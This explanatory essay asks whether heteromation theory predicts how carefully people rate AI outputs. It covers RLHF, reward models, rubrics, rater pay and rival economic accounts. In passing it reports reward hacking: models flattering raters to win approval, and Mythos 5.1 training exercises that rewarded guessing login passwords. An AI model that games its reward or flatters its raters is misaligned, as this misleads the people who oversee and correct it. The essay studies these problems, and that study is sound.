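# Heteromation and AI feedback work: do non-monetary rewards predict how well people rate AI outputs?

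## What do people who rate AI outputs do?

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems rely on people to judge their systems' outputs. A person reads a prompt and one or more machine-written answers, then records which answer is better, or how good a single answer is. Developers use these judgments to train models to give answers people favour, and to compare finished models. A rater is anyone, paid or unpaid, whose judgments are used for either purpose.

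Many raters work for little or no pay. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined the word heteromation for the extraction of economic value from free or low-cost human labour in computer networks. They explain why people supply this labour partly by rewards such as enjoyment or recognition, but they did not forecast rating errors. Whether the same rewards predict how carefully and consistently people rate, and how easily someone can game the result, is a separate question. The answer depends partly on what happens to a rating after the rater submits it.

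### From one choice to a trained model

Hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies for its developer, OpenAI, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked instruction guides and the rating system itself. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a prompt that a real ChatGPT user typed, without the username but sometimes with a summary of that user's past requests. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's replies.

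In the simplest version of the task, a preference comparison, the rater judges which of two outputs is better. Say a user has asked how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A gives a number of days and a storage tip. Answer B is longer and more cheerful but never gives a number. The rater picks A. A bare comparison records only the prompt, the winner and the loser. It omits the rater's reasons and whether the rater read B to the end, so a careful choice looks the same as a careless one.

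The classic method for training a model on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on a broad range of language tasks. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data firm Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. To collect comparisons faster, it asked them to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

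The comparisons then go into a reward model, which is a model trained on human ratings to score AI outputs. (The "reward" is a number that steers the AI in training. The rater gets nothing from it.) Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in scores, in the form that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives:

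$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores the two rice answers at 1.8 for A and 0.6 for B. The difference is 1.2, and 1/(1 + e^−1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 in 100 raters would choose A. Scores of 11.8 and 10.6 would give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference, so a single score doesn't measure quality by itself.

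Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) equates with logistic regression on score differences. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This penalty is about 0.26 if the rater chose A, the more probable choice, and about 1.5 if the rater chose B. Choosing B also pushes the scores more than three times as strongly as choosing A.

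The effect of careless rating on the scores depends on whether the errors are random or favour one kind of answer. In the same example, if one rater in five clicks at random, A's share of the choices falls from 77 in 100 to about 71, and the best-fitting difference in scores shrinks from 1.2 to about 0.9. The reward model still ranks A first. If those raters instead always pick the longer, more cheerful answer, which here is B, A's share drops to about 61 and the difference to about 0.5. Had only 60 in 100 of the careful raters favoured A, this bias would have put B ahead. Collecting more ratings of this kind would not help, because the reward model would only learn the bias more exactly.

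Even when raters are well chosen, reward models predict their choices imperfectly. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. Random guessing would get 50% right, and raters disagree with each other too often for any model to reach 100%.

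Raters take no part in the last stage. OpenAI had the language model answer about 31,000 prompts with no human labels and used the reward model to score each answer. A learning algorithm then shifted the language model towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty for departing from the starting version kept it from moving too far towards kinds of answers that were rare in the human choices used to train the reward model. After this training, raters preferred the biggest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of direct comparisons.

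A modest number of human choices therefore determines a very large number of machine scores, and any habit the raters share carries over into those scores. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pointed out that the reward model learns from raters' approval, so a model can exploit the gap between what is good and what raters approve of, for example by flattering them. Direct preference optimisation, a close relative of RLHF, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the recorded pairs, but the rater's job is the same.

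It is less clear what raters are supposed to judge. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles they might have. Raters may extend the designers' views by answering as the designers would if they had the time. They may provide independent evidence, such as whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or they may have some authority of their own to settle how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public might. Asking raters which answer best fits company policy matches the first role, while asking which answer they prefer could fit the third.

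The distinction affects how to judge whether raters do their work well. Designers who want stand-ins can reasonably test them with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in among the ordinary ones. If designers want to learn what people prefer, there may be no known answer, and a disagreement between two raters can itself be a finding. Coyne found that developers rarely say which role raters have.

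### Who rates, and what they get for it

The people behind the ratings come to the task in quite different ways. Four arrangements cover most of them.

| Arrangement | What the rater does | What the rater receives |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers building an open dataset | Write and rate sample conversations that others may use for training | No pay; the finished dataset, on the same terms as everyone else |
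| Visitors to a public comparison site | Put a question to two models and vote for the better answer | No pay; free answers from the models |
| Users of a commercial chatbot | Press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two replies | No pay for the rating; the answer they came for |
| Paid freelancers and contract staff | Rank, score and criticise answers under written instructions | Money, by the hour or by the task |

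All four may also bring affective rewards, such as fun, recognition or a sense of helping, but these vary from person to person and operators can't list them as pay.

Unpaid votes can matter commercially. LMArena uses them to rank AI models on a public leaderboard, which *The Guardian* cited in September 2025 to compare Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with an OpenAI model. The article, excerpted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), was mostly about paid raters. Google uses thousands of them, hired through outside firms, to check its models' answers in fields from medicine to astrophysics.

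Ordinary users rate outputs while using a chatbot. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT shows a user two replies and asks which is better. They presume that OpenAI trains a future reward model on the choice, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. Casper and colleagues expected cost to push companies towards free data of this kind, and warned that it could be biased or even deliberately poisoned. They also worried that paid raters have a reason to cut corners, because developers often pay by the example.

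Pay varies. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects on the platform Outlier paid between $17 and $20 an hour. She worked mainly in half-hour blocks, reading real, anonymised chats with products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI and rating the replies against a written list of criteria, or rubric. OpenAI has paid freelancers at least $50 an hour through the firm Handshake AI, according to a news report excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*. That project has employed 3,000 to 4,000 people, but they invent realistic work tasks for the model, so they are not raters in the narrow sense.

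Rating now overlaps with other training work. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who lost her marketing work to automation and then took jobs from the data company Mercor. On her first project, she wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and the client cancelled the project within days. On her next project, she did ordinary rating work, scoring real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Mercor had her accept monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her whose model she was training.

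### Where people still rate in 2026

Developers can use fewer human raters by having another AI make the choices. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* using PaLM 2, a language model from 2023. They trained some models on human choices and others on the choices of an off-the-shelf language model, then asked people to compare the results. People preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to those of a baseline without either kind of feedback 73% of the time, and the AI-feedback model's summaries 71% of the time. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred each about equally often. In a test of harmlessness, they judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. For these tasks,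 developers could already replace human choices in training, but they still needed people to check that the replacement had worked.

Two further substitutes have since become common, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists them alongside human feedback as sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code, so nobody has to give a preference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that this method requires an outcome a program can check. Preference-based reward models apply far more widely, but they need preference data and it can be hard to see what they reward.

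Rubrics are meant for the cases in between. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted marks are combined into the training reward. For the rice question, a rubric might give five points for stating a number of days and two for advice on storage, and subtract three for padding. Answer A would then score 7 and answer B −3, without a human reading either.

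Someone still has to decide that the number of days is worth five points, and much of the paid work has moved to writing such criteria. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write them, 科技迷M reports, because no objective test exists for a good financial analysis or good advertising copy. Once experts have written the criteria, an AI judge can apply them as often as the developer likes, at low cost. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), which used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, an AI judge scored the model's answers through 50 steps of training for about $12 in total.

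Software can even write the criteria. In *Rubricon* (2026), researchers used rubrics that software had generated and refined to train a model to answer health questions, with promising results. They tested the model by grading its answers to 500 held-out prompts against rubrics written by experts.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the company engages crowd workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad behaviour. The card does not give the number of workers or judgments. It also describes training in which the grader may be a language model or a fixed automatic rule. In tests of the finished model's behaviour, an AI investigator ran about 4,100 sessions and an AI judge scored them. Across the wider assessment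 of the model's conduct, experts reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand, while the automated tests generated tens of thousands.

Cox's evidence suggests that OpenAI's contractors work on qualities that have no readily available automatic test. The documents show them training ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. In 2026, Coyne still described RLHF as the dominant method among those that learn from annotators' preferences, but this doesn't establish how much of a model's training relies on preferences.

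People therefore remain necessary to these systems, but the evidence is much stronger for some roles than for others. It is strong for experts who write criteria and for people who check whether an automatic grader rewards the right thing. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found through manual review that some computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing login passwords. A fuller audit then found that about half of the company's computer-use exercises either encouraged this sort of cheating or made it possible. The evidence is weaker for people who casually click thumbs-up. No published evidence shows that a company needs these clicks to train a model, though it may well find them useful and cheap.

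## What is heteromation, and how does it explain why people take part?

Ekbia and Nardi wrote about cheap and unpaid labour in computer systems about ten years before chatbots became popular. Ekbia, then at Indiana University, had written a critical study of artificial intelligence. Nardi, an anthropologist at the University of California, Irvine, had written an ethnography of the online game *World of Warcraft*. Both had noticed that supposedly automatic systems often depend on a lot of human effort, and they wanted to know why people supply it.

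### From game roles to a theory of labour

An early form of the idea appears in "Inverse Instrumentality", Ekbia and Nardi's 2012 chapter about how technologies turn patients and game players into objects. The title refers to people becoming components that a system needs in order to run, the reverse of the usual view of technology as an instrument that people use. Games offered good examples. *Playing with Strangers* (2014) quotes Ekbia and Nardi's remark that players in temporary teams "served primarily to fill out the roles", so that the team could finish a contest and win equipment. Sometimes the players did not interact at all.

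The term heteromation dates from a 2014 article in the online journal *First Monday*. Its abstract, which appears on the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) page *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, contrasts automation, which aimed to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, with heteromated systems, which "push critical tasks to end users as indispensable mediators". A mediator here is a person without whom the machine can't produce its result. The article's examples were Amazon's task marketplace Mechanical Turk, two video games and social media. In a later talk, *Why I Haven't Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, Nardi (2017) said that in automation the "machine gives labor", while in heteromation the "machine takes labor".

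The Roomba is a small-scale example of heteromation. Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović (2015), in *On the Margins of the Machine*, note that the manufacturer sells it as autonomous, yet its owner has to clear the floor, block the gaps where it gets stuck and rescue it from parts of the house it can't navigate. They distinguish this from "mixed autonomy", in which a robot does some tasks alone and asks a person for help with others, such as identifying an image. They argue that the machine in a heteromated system is never really autonomous.

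They also describe a pattern that they had seen across several areas of computing:

1. Someone introduces an innovation that promises to automate an activity and spare people effort.
2. Technical limits prevent the promise from coming true in full.
3. People make up the shortfall, as users, customers, participants or cheap labourers.
4. Their contribution goes unacknowledged and unrewarded.

The paper's main example is PARO, a robot baby seal designed for people with dementia. Its inventor described it as acting autonomously, and several studies found that it improved patients' moods and lowered their stress. But when Šabanović and two colleagues watched people use it in an American nursing home, patients often ignored the seal until staff or relatives encouraged them. A therapist kept sessions going by asking questions and pointing out what other patients were doing with the robot. So carers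 had helped produce benefits that the earlier studies credited to the robot.

Ekbia and colleagues concluded from this that studies correlating variables alone can't show how patients encounter the robot or what the people around it contribute. They would probably distrust a study that used their work to predict ratings but recorded raters' rewards and error rates without looking at how the raters worked.

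Chatbots fit the first three steps of the pattern fairly well, although Ekbia and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves. Language models were supposed to handle requests in plain words, early models often failed to do what users asked, and OpenAI hired people to help close the gap. The fourth step fits only some raters. OpenAI paid the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, and it described their work in print, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up gets neither money nor credit. A finished chatbot also differs from a Roomba in that it can answer without a rater standing by, since the raters did their work during training.

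The 2017 book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, redefined heteromation in economic terms, as the extraction of value from cheap or free labour, however the system works. In the review *Reading :: Heteromation*, Spinuzzi (2020), a scholar of workplace communication, traces the argument to Marx, who thought that profit comes from human labour and that the rate of profit therefore tends to fall as machines raise productivity. Ekbia and Nardi present heteromation as a capitalist answer to this problem, because networks give companies access to masses of people whom they barely pay. The book's account of participation can be useful even to readers who reject Marx's theory of profit, because it rests on case studies of what people do and what they get for it.

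The book sorts heteromated labour into five kinds: communicative, cognitive, creative, emotional and organising. The publisher's description, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Heteromation as the New Division of Labor Between Machines and Humans*, puts microwork (small online tasks for small payments) under cognitive labour. Rating AI outputs would fit best there too.

The two definitions cover different raters. The 2014 wording requires that the system need the person. Experts who write grading criteria for AI answers would easily qualify, but people who casually click thumbs-up might not, because developers may not need their clicks. The 2017 wording requires that someone gain from low-cost labour. The casual clickers then qualify, while a freelancer on $50 an hour is doubtful. Ekbia and Nardi never fixed a wage above which labour stops being low-cost. In *From Form to Content* (2018), they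 wrote of people who provide labour in "unrewarded or minimally rewarded ways", which is just as vague about the limit.

### Rewards, money and coercion

One of the book's three guiding questions is how people come to take part. The book identifies three mechanisms: "social and emotional rewards, monetary compensation, and coercion". Social and emotional rewards have attracted the most attention, and the 2015 paper lists them most specifically.

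The first item on that list is micro-validation, which means small signs of approval such as likes, follows and endorsements on social media. Games offer cognitive stimulation, the pleasure of using one's mind. Fitness trackers such as Fitbit offer enhanced physical capacity. The last is altruism, for which the paper cites research on "human ATMs" in Brazil, who help others use banking services.

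In a review, *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, Irani (2021) summarises the book's account of these helpers. Banks placed "self-service" kiosks in shops and offices far from the cities, but many customers could not use them alone. Shop owners and internet café workers turned customers' requests into computer operations, made repairs and gave advice. They received no share of the value the banks gained. They told researchers they took part out of civic duty and because they valued their relationships with their neighbours.

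Ekbia and colleagues also claim that heteromated systems offer a "compelling but sparse reward structure". They don't define "sparse", but they probably mean that the rewards are few or small compared with the work, and cheap for the company to provide, yet enough to keep people going. A "like" costs a social media company almost nothing, and it may persuade someone to write another post that the company can sell advertising alongside.

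The other claim is that the reward system often hides that people are working. The paper gives video games and social media as examples, and it makes a similar point about robots. The researcher Cynthia Breazeal gave the robot Kismet an infant-like face and manner, which encouraged people to be patient with it. People who help such a robot may feel they are looking after it, when they are also supplying what its software lacks. The book finds something similar in citizen science, where volunteers collect or sort data for researchers. According to Irani, Ekbia and Nardi argue that designers shape these projects to "give the impression that participants volunteer and are not working for free".

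But a reward can motivate people without hiding the fact that they are working. *World of Warcraft* players write add-ons, small programs that improve the game, and give them away. Blizzard, the game's producer, has built some of this work into its games. Nardi reports that the programmers see this as "a badge of honor", not exploitation. Both writing add-ons and posting holiday photographs count as heteromation, but the programmers presumably know that they are working, while the person who posts photographs may never have thought of it as work.

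The second mechanism is money. Coercion, another mechanism, includes pressure without threats, as when a shop makes the alternative to self-checkout slower or removes it. In *Automation and Heteromation*, a blog post about the book, Nardi and Ekbia say that people are "seduced into" gaming and social media but "forced to" take part in self-service and in "gatekeeper" sites such as Academia.edu. The 2015 paper adds that some people do heteromated work because they feel it is part of their job, and others because of social norms or habit, but it doesn't call these gentler pressures coercion. A nursing-home worker who coaxes a patient to stroke PARO might do it for any of these reasons, and might also enjoy it.

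Heteromation involves more than likes and badges. It also includes paid microwork and things people do grudgingly, which Nardi left out in a 2017 talk that described heteromation as a relation that extracts value from "uncompensated everyday activity with the technologies we love". Two years earlier, in *The Political Economy of Computing*, Ekbia and Nardi (2015) had complained that admirers of "peer production", in which people create things together online without pay, were perhaps too focused on its "short-term affective rewards". They also pointed to a longer trend, in which some people supply content for free and the price falls for others who used to sell similar work. The book's chapter on participation is subtitled "A Story of Rewards (and Punishments)".

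According to the theory, people take part for some mixture of felt rewards, money and pressure. It doesn't predict what the mixture will be in a new case. Ekbia and Nardi built the theory from their own fieldwork and a close reading of other people's research. That is good evidence that a motive exists, but much weaker evidence of how much each motive contributes or what would happen if a company removed one. The three mechanisms, as Ekbia and Nardi describe them, also don't indicate whether people will do the work carefully.

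### Paid tasks and unpaid judges

Little of the heteromation account depends on the work being fun, as Mechanical Turk shows. Companies post tasks there that software handles badly, and people complete them for small payments. Irani, who has studied the site, calls the arrangement "human-as-computation" and gives the example of finding a puppy among a horde of cats, which is easy for a person. The company gets back an answer much as it would from a program. Ekbia and Nardi write in their book that "the person and the person's labor disappear" and only the output remains, a passage Sicart (2021) quotes in *Playful Capitalism, or Play as an Instrument of Capital*.

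Nardi and Ekbia put workers' earnings in 2017 at about $2 an hour. Some economists had described this as extra income, but Nardi and Ekbia replied that many workers needed it for basic living expenses. In their 2015 article, they called the tasks "taxing and repetitive". Nardi and two colleagues had also surveyed these workers and found that they saw benefits besides the pay, but her account with Ekbia focuses on low wages and need. Someone who can't afford to turn down $2 an hour is under pressure to work even if nobody orders them to, so in this case it is hard to separate payment from coercion.

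The game *League of Legends* is the closest of their cases to AI feedback. Teams partly or wholly of strangers play matches that last about 50 minutes, and some players insult or sabotage their teammates. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) reports that the game's maker, Riot Games, received thousands of complaints about disruptive behaviour almost every day. From May 2011 to April 2014, Riot dealt with many of these complaints through the Tribunal, which let players judge one another.

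A player who volunteered as a judge received a randomly chosen case, with chat logs and statistics from the relevant matches, and voted to punish or pardon the accused. Several players judged each case, and an algorithm then processed their votes and decided the penalty. The judges earned no money, but MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal* reported at the launch that those who voted with the majority would receive "Influence points". Players could spend these on new gear and characters, according to PC Gamer's *Riot Games hopes tribunal system will clean up League of Legends community*.

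These points don't fit neatly under either of the first two mechanisms. Players can exchange them for things they might otherwise have to work or pay for, so the points are more than a pleasant feeling, though they aren't cash. Riot also awarded them for agreeing with other judges, whether or not the verdict was right. Some judges may have cared more about improving behavior in the game, or simply have enjoyed judging.

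Nardi says that Riot collected judgments for three years and automated the system once it had established what players considered acceptable. AI developers do something similar when they collect human ratings of outputs and then have software do the rating. (In the talk, Nardi doesn't draw this comparison or explain how the automated system used the votes.) Many players wanted the Tribunal back because they thought its replacement didn't account for the context of play. Nardi's chief complaint was that players had done valuable work but had no power over how Riot ran the system or when it ended.

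### Applying the idea to AI

In November 2016 Google released *Quick, Draw!*, a free web game in which a player has 20 seconds to draw something, such as a bicycle, while a neural network tries to guess what it is. A round has six drawings, and afterwards the player can look at how the network made its guesses. The game became popular almost immediately, and Google later published the drawings as a dataset.

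Miguel Sicart, who studies play at the IT University of Copenhagen, reads Google's *Quick, Draw!* as a case of heteromation. Image-recognition systems learn from labelled examples, and labelling them is usually tedious. In *Quick, Draw!*, players are told what to draw, and that instruction is used as the label. If the instruction is to draw a bicycle, the drawing goes into the dataset as a bicycle, so nobody has to tag it later. Sicart calls this labour "camouflaged as play". He sees nothing wrong with playing the game, but thinks Google should make it explicit that players are also producing data.

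Sicart argues that play serves this purpose so well because software requires people to follow exact rules, and players accept a game's rules voluntarily. While the game lasts, they don't much care what the rules are for. A company that turns data entry into a game therefore gets people to follow its procedure willingly, without asking where the data goes. He applies the same reasoning to paid work. Amazon gave some warehouse workers games in which they competed to fulfil their tasks, with prizes such as tokens of appreciation, company-branded goods and occasionally electronics. These workers were already there for their wages, and the games were meant to speed them up and relieve their boredom. Sicart suspects the games also led workers to see each other as rivals instead of allies.

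*Quick, Draw!* clearly illustrates how a reward can hide work, but Sicart's evidence comes from the game's design. He did not interview players, so his article can't show how many of them failed to realise that Google was keeping their drawings, or would have minded. The economic value to Google is also uncertain, because it gave the dataset away and Sicart only infers from the data that it could have a commercial use, in software that recognises hasty drawings in a note-taking program. A volunteer who would happily have drawn bicycles for a public dataset is a poor example of exploitation, even if the drawings turn out to be valuable.

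*Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) applies the concept to the AI industry as a whole. It describes people who annotate data, moderate content and check facts, often in insecure conditions, and how platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Appen organise this labour and keep it out of sight. Its examples range from training self-driving cars to moderating misinformation. Labelling an image for a car differs somewhat from choosing between two chatbot replies, but the same platforms can deliver both kinds of task, and in both a company turns many small human judgments into a product that it presents as intelligent.

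Nemer and Sobral put much less weight on pleasure than Sicart does. In a passage in the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, they attribute this hidden work to global economic inequality, to platforms that place a low value on certain kinds of labour, and to stories about automation that hide how much it relies on people. A player of *Quick, Draw!* and an annotator who needs rent money both produce training data. Sicart attributes the player's participation to the appeal of the game, while Nemer and Sobral attribute the annotator's mainly to a lack of better-paid options. Ekbia and Nardi's three mechanisms allow for both explanations, which is useful for describing the industry but less helpful for predicting how a particular group of raters will behave.

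### Are the cases too different?

Spinuzzi recommends the book but is not convinced by its argument. He finds the examples too scattered to support a single conclusion, and he examines one of them at length. Ekbia and Nardi say that supermarket self-checkout replaces a paid cashier with an unpaid customer. Spinuzzi answers that this assumes checkout service is naturally part of what shoppers pay for. One could equally say that shops once had to bundle the service with the groceries because customers might otherwise have left without paying, and that machines now let shops sell the groceries without it.

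On that view, the customer makes an ordinary trade. Few drivers would choose a full-service petrol station after comparing the prices, and people who buy groceries don't usually object to doing the cooking themselves. In April 2020, Spinuzzi added that he had come to prefer self-checkout because it kept him away from other people during the pandemic. He allows that a shop might keep charging for a service it no longer provides. Showing this would require separating out the costs, which he says Ekbia and Nardi did not do. He also doubts that self-checkout belongs in the same category as social media, where people create value for a company just by using its product, or Mechanical Turk, where they do tasks for pay.

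Ekbia and Nardi can reply that they never claimed the activities were alike. In each case, a company uses a computer network to get useful labour from people, pays them little or nothing, and keeps the gains. Irani considers this breadth a merit, because scholars who study gaming, microwork and social media separately had tended to overlook cases such as the Brazilian kiosk helpers. She compares heteromation with the trade in matsutake mushrooms, which the anthropologist Anna Tsing has described. Hobbyists and small traders gather the mushrooms in burnt forests, some for money and some because they love the forest, and merchants profit without needing to understand or sustain what brings the gatherers there. Similarly, a platform can profit from people who take part for quite different reasons.

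The concept also has limits, though they are not entirely firm. In their 2018 essay, Ekbia and Nardi say that low-paid jobs in fast food, construction and coffee bars are not heteromated, so the term doesn't cover all bad work. They count Uber drivers as heteromated, but they also say that heteromation lets people work anywhere as long as they have a computing device, which is hardly true of drivers, who have to go where their passengers need them.

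This reply answers Spinuzzi's objection about who gains, but it doesn't explain much about why people take part. If a shopper wants lower prices, an annotator needs rent money and a gamer enjoys the game, grouping them together does little to help us predict how any of them will act. The same is true of raters. A visitor who compares two chatbots for free gets answers in return and may consider that fair, as Spinuzzi does at the checkout. Whether it is fair depends on what the vote is worth to the company and what the answers are worth to the visitor, and the theory of heteromation offers no way to measure either.

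### Who does the work, and is it satisfying?

Irani is more sympathetic to the project, but she raises a deeper objection to its account of motives. She points out that the book doesn't engage with research on digital labour by scholars of race and gender. Ekbia and Nardi show that companies treat certain human abilities as free for the taking, but they don't explain why this happens so much more readily to some people's abilities than to others'. Irani's own research on Mechanical Turk connects this difference to a division in early computing between celebrated scientists and the human "computers" whose contribution seemed menial beside theirs. She sees an old hierarchy as well as the new development in capitalism that Ekbia and Nardi describe.

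She uses a study by the media scholar Lisa Nakamura to question the idea that people take part for emotional satisfaction. Nakamura described Black women on Twitter who reported the bullying and harassment they received there. Their unpaid reports helped the company moderate its platform. The women were trying to protect themselves, and it would be perverse to call this a search for enjoyment or recognition.

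The best reply is that Ekbia and Nardi never made emotional satisfaction the only motive. The book also lists coercion, and the 2015 paper mentions duty and social norms. "Coercion" in their broad sense could cover the pressure on a woman who has to report abuse to keep using Twitter in peace, but the fit is loose. Twitter did not require the report, and the pressure came from the harassers, who had no interest in improving moderation. Avoiding harm looks more like a separate motive. It may matter for chatbots too, since someone who marks a reply as offensive gives the developer useful data but may get no pleasure from doing so.

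Ekbia and Nardi had set out their priorities on race and gender before Irani wrote. In *Social Inequality and HCI*, a 2016 paper about research on human-computer interaction, they called feminism and critical theory "close in spirit" to their own approach but said that neither provided a theory of social class or of how digital technology extracts value. That is a reason to add class to the analysis, but not to leave out race and gender, and it doesn't address Irani's complaint that the people who do this work are not a random sample of the population. Two people can do the same task at the same rate of pay, and one of them may be much less free to stop.

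## What does the account predict about effort, consistency and gaming?

Ekbia and Nardi explain why people do heteromated work, but not how well they do it. Predictions about ratings therefore require extending their account, and if a prediction fails, the extension may be what is wrong. The four predictions here are inferences from what they wrote, though fairly natural ones.

Ekbia and colleagues might object to the exercise itself, because they have doubts about studies that only correlate variables. A researcher can't tell from an error rate, for instance, whether a rater was bored, misread the instructions or was minding a child.

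But in their paper on robots, Ekbia and colleagues also ask a causal question about heteromated systems, "Why does it work?", and want to know which reward structures get people to take part. They even offer a forecast, suggesting that older people, carers and children could train robots for wages as low as Mechanical Turk's, or for "simply the gratifications of cognitive stimulation and altruistic impulses". If gratification can replace wages, making a task more gratifying should change how many people will do it for little money, and researchers can check that. They also call for "objective research" on the benefits of social robots, so they don't reject measurement altogether.

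A test of the account is therefore fair if it examines raters' motives and includes some observation of them at work. Such a test can't show whether the economic half of the account is right, because a company may profit from free ratings even if many of them are careless.

### Four predictions

The prediction closest to Ekbia and Nardi's own words is that people will rate AI outputs for less than an ordinary wage when they find the task satisfying. Low pay alone is poor evidence for this, because people with no better offer, like many of the Mechanical Turk workers Nardi and Ekbia describe, may accept a bad wage for a dull task. A proper test would offer people with similar job options either a dull rating task or an interesting one, then lower the pay until they stopped. If the interesting task kept no more people than the dull one, the prediction would be wrong.

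Raters motivated by satisfaction should also put more effort into the parts of the task they like and neglect the tedious parts. On Chatbot Arena, the comparison site behind the LMArena leaderboard, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from "Model A" and "Model B", and can continue the conversation before voting for one of them, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The names are a small reward for a curious visitor, who sees them even after a careless vote. Such a visitor might think hard about the prompt and enjoy a lively answer without checking any dates in it.

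Time on the page would be a rough measure of this effort, since a slow rater may have stepped away. Researchers could instead plant equally serious errors in passages that raters find interesting and passages that they find dull. If raters caught errors equally often in both kinds of passage, or if their attention depended on pay and supervision but not on interest, that would count against the prediction.

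The account also predicts that raters who come for different non-monetary rewards will judge by different standards. Someone who wants help with programming may favor code that runs, while someone who wants amusement may favor a joke. Each could be consistent and still disagree with the other. If the prediction is right, raters who came for the same reason should agree with each other more than with the rest, even when everyone judges the same pairs of answers. Using the same pairs matters because people who want programming help and people who want amusement also write different prompts.

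Chatbot Arena allows part of this test. A large and changing public has judged the same models there over many months. Many of those models are fixed versions, so a change in verdicts on these can't come from the model. It could still come from different prompts or stronger opponents, and a vote doesn't record why the voter came.

Disagreement by itself would not support the prediction, because people with similar motives also disagree. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science undergraduates who were keen on language technology. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They scored answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities including reasoning and writing style. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect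 agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best of the 20 results was about 0.27 and five were below zero, though four people are a small sample.

The account also predicts that unpaid raters have little reason to game ratings for money, since they earn nothing by rushing, but may favour outputs that please them or a side they support. Blind voting makes it harder to support a company by name, though a fan may recognise a model's style. The prediction applies only if nobody pays the rater, because a person who votes for free on a public site may work for a developer that wants its model to rank higher.

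Raters with no reason to cheat may still have no reason to take care. Zhao and colleagues call visitors who vote at random "apathetic", and point out that free access to chatbots attracts people without rewarding good votes. The prediction would fail if unpaid raters showed no more partiality than paid ones once researchers had controlled for answer quality. It would also be weakened if unpaid raters took shortcuts as often as raters on piece rates and showed no consistent bias.

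### Three rival accounts

Economists usually start with a rater's pay and the effort the work takes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply this approach to preference comparisons. In their model, a rater chooses a quality level between 0 and 1, and higher quality takes more effort. The company can't observe that choice directly, so the rater is tempted to save effort. They don't assume bad intentions, and they mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as other causes of poor ratings. They propose monitoring a sample of each rater's work and tying pay to the result.

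Tying pay to results can make matters worse if the company measures only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why with a model of a worker who divides attention between two activities. For a rater, these could be checking answers, which takes time *t*₁, and getting through comparisons, which takes time *t*₂. The developer counts the comparisons but can't see the checking. Pay is

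$$S = \alpha x + \beta$$

where *x* is the measured output, α is the piece rate and β is a fixed wage. The personal cost of the work depends only on the total time, *t*₁ + *t*₂. An extra minute therefore costs the rater the same wherever it goes, but it raises pay only if it goes into speed. With any positive piece rate, the rater stops checking altogether. If unchecked comparisons are worthless to the developer, the best piece rate is zero.

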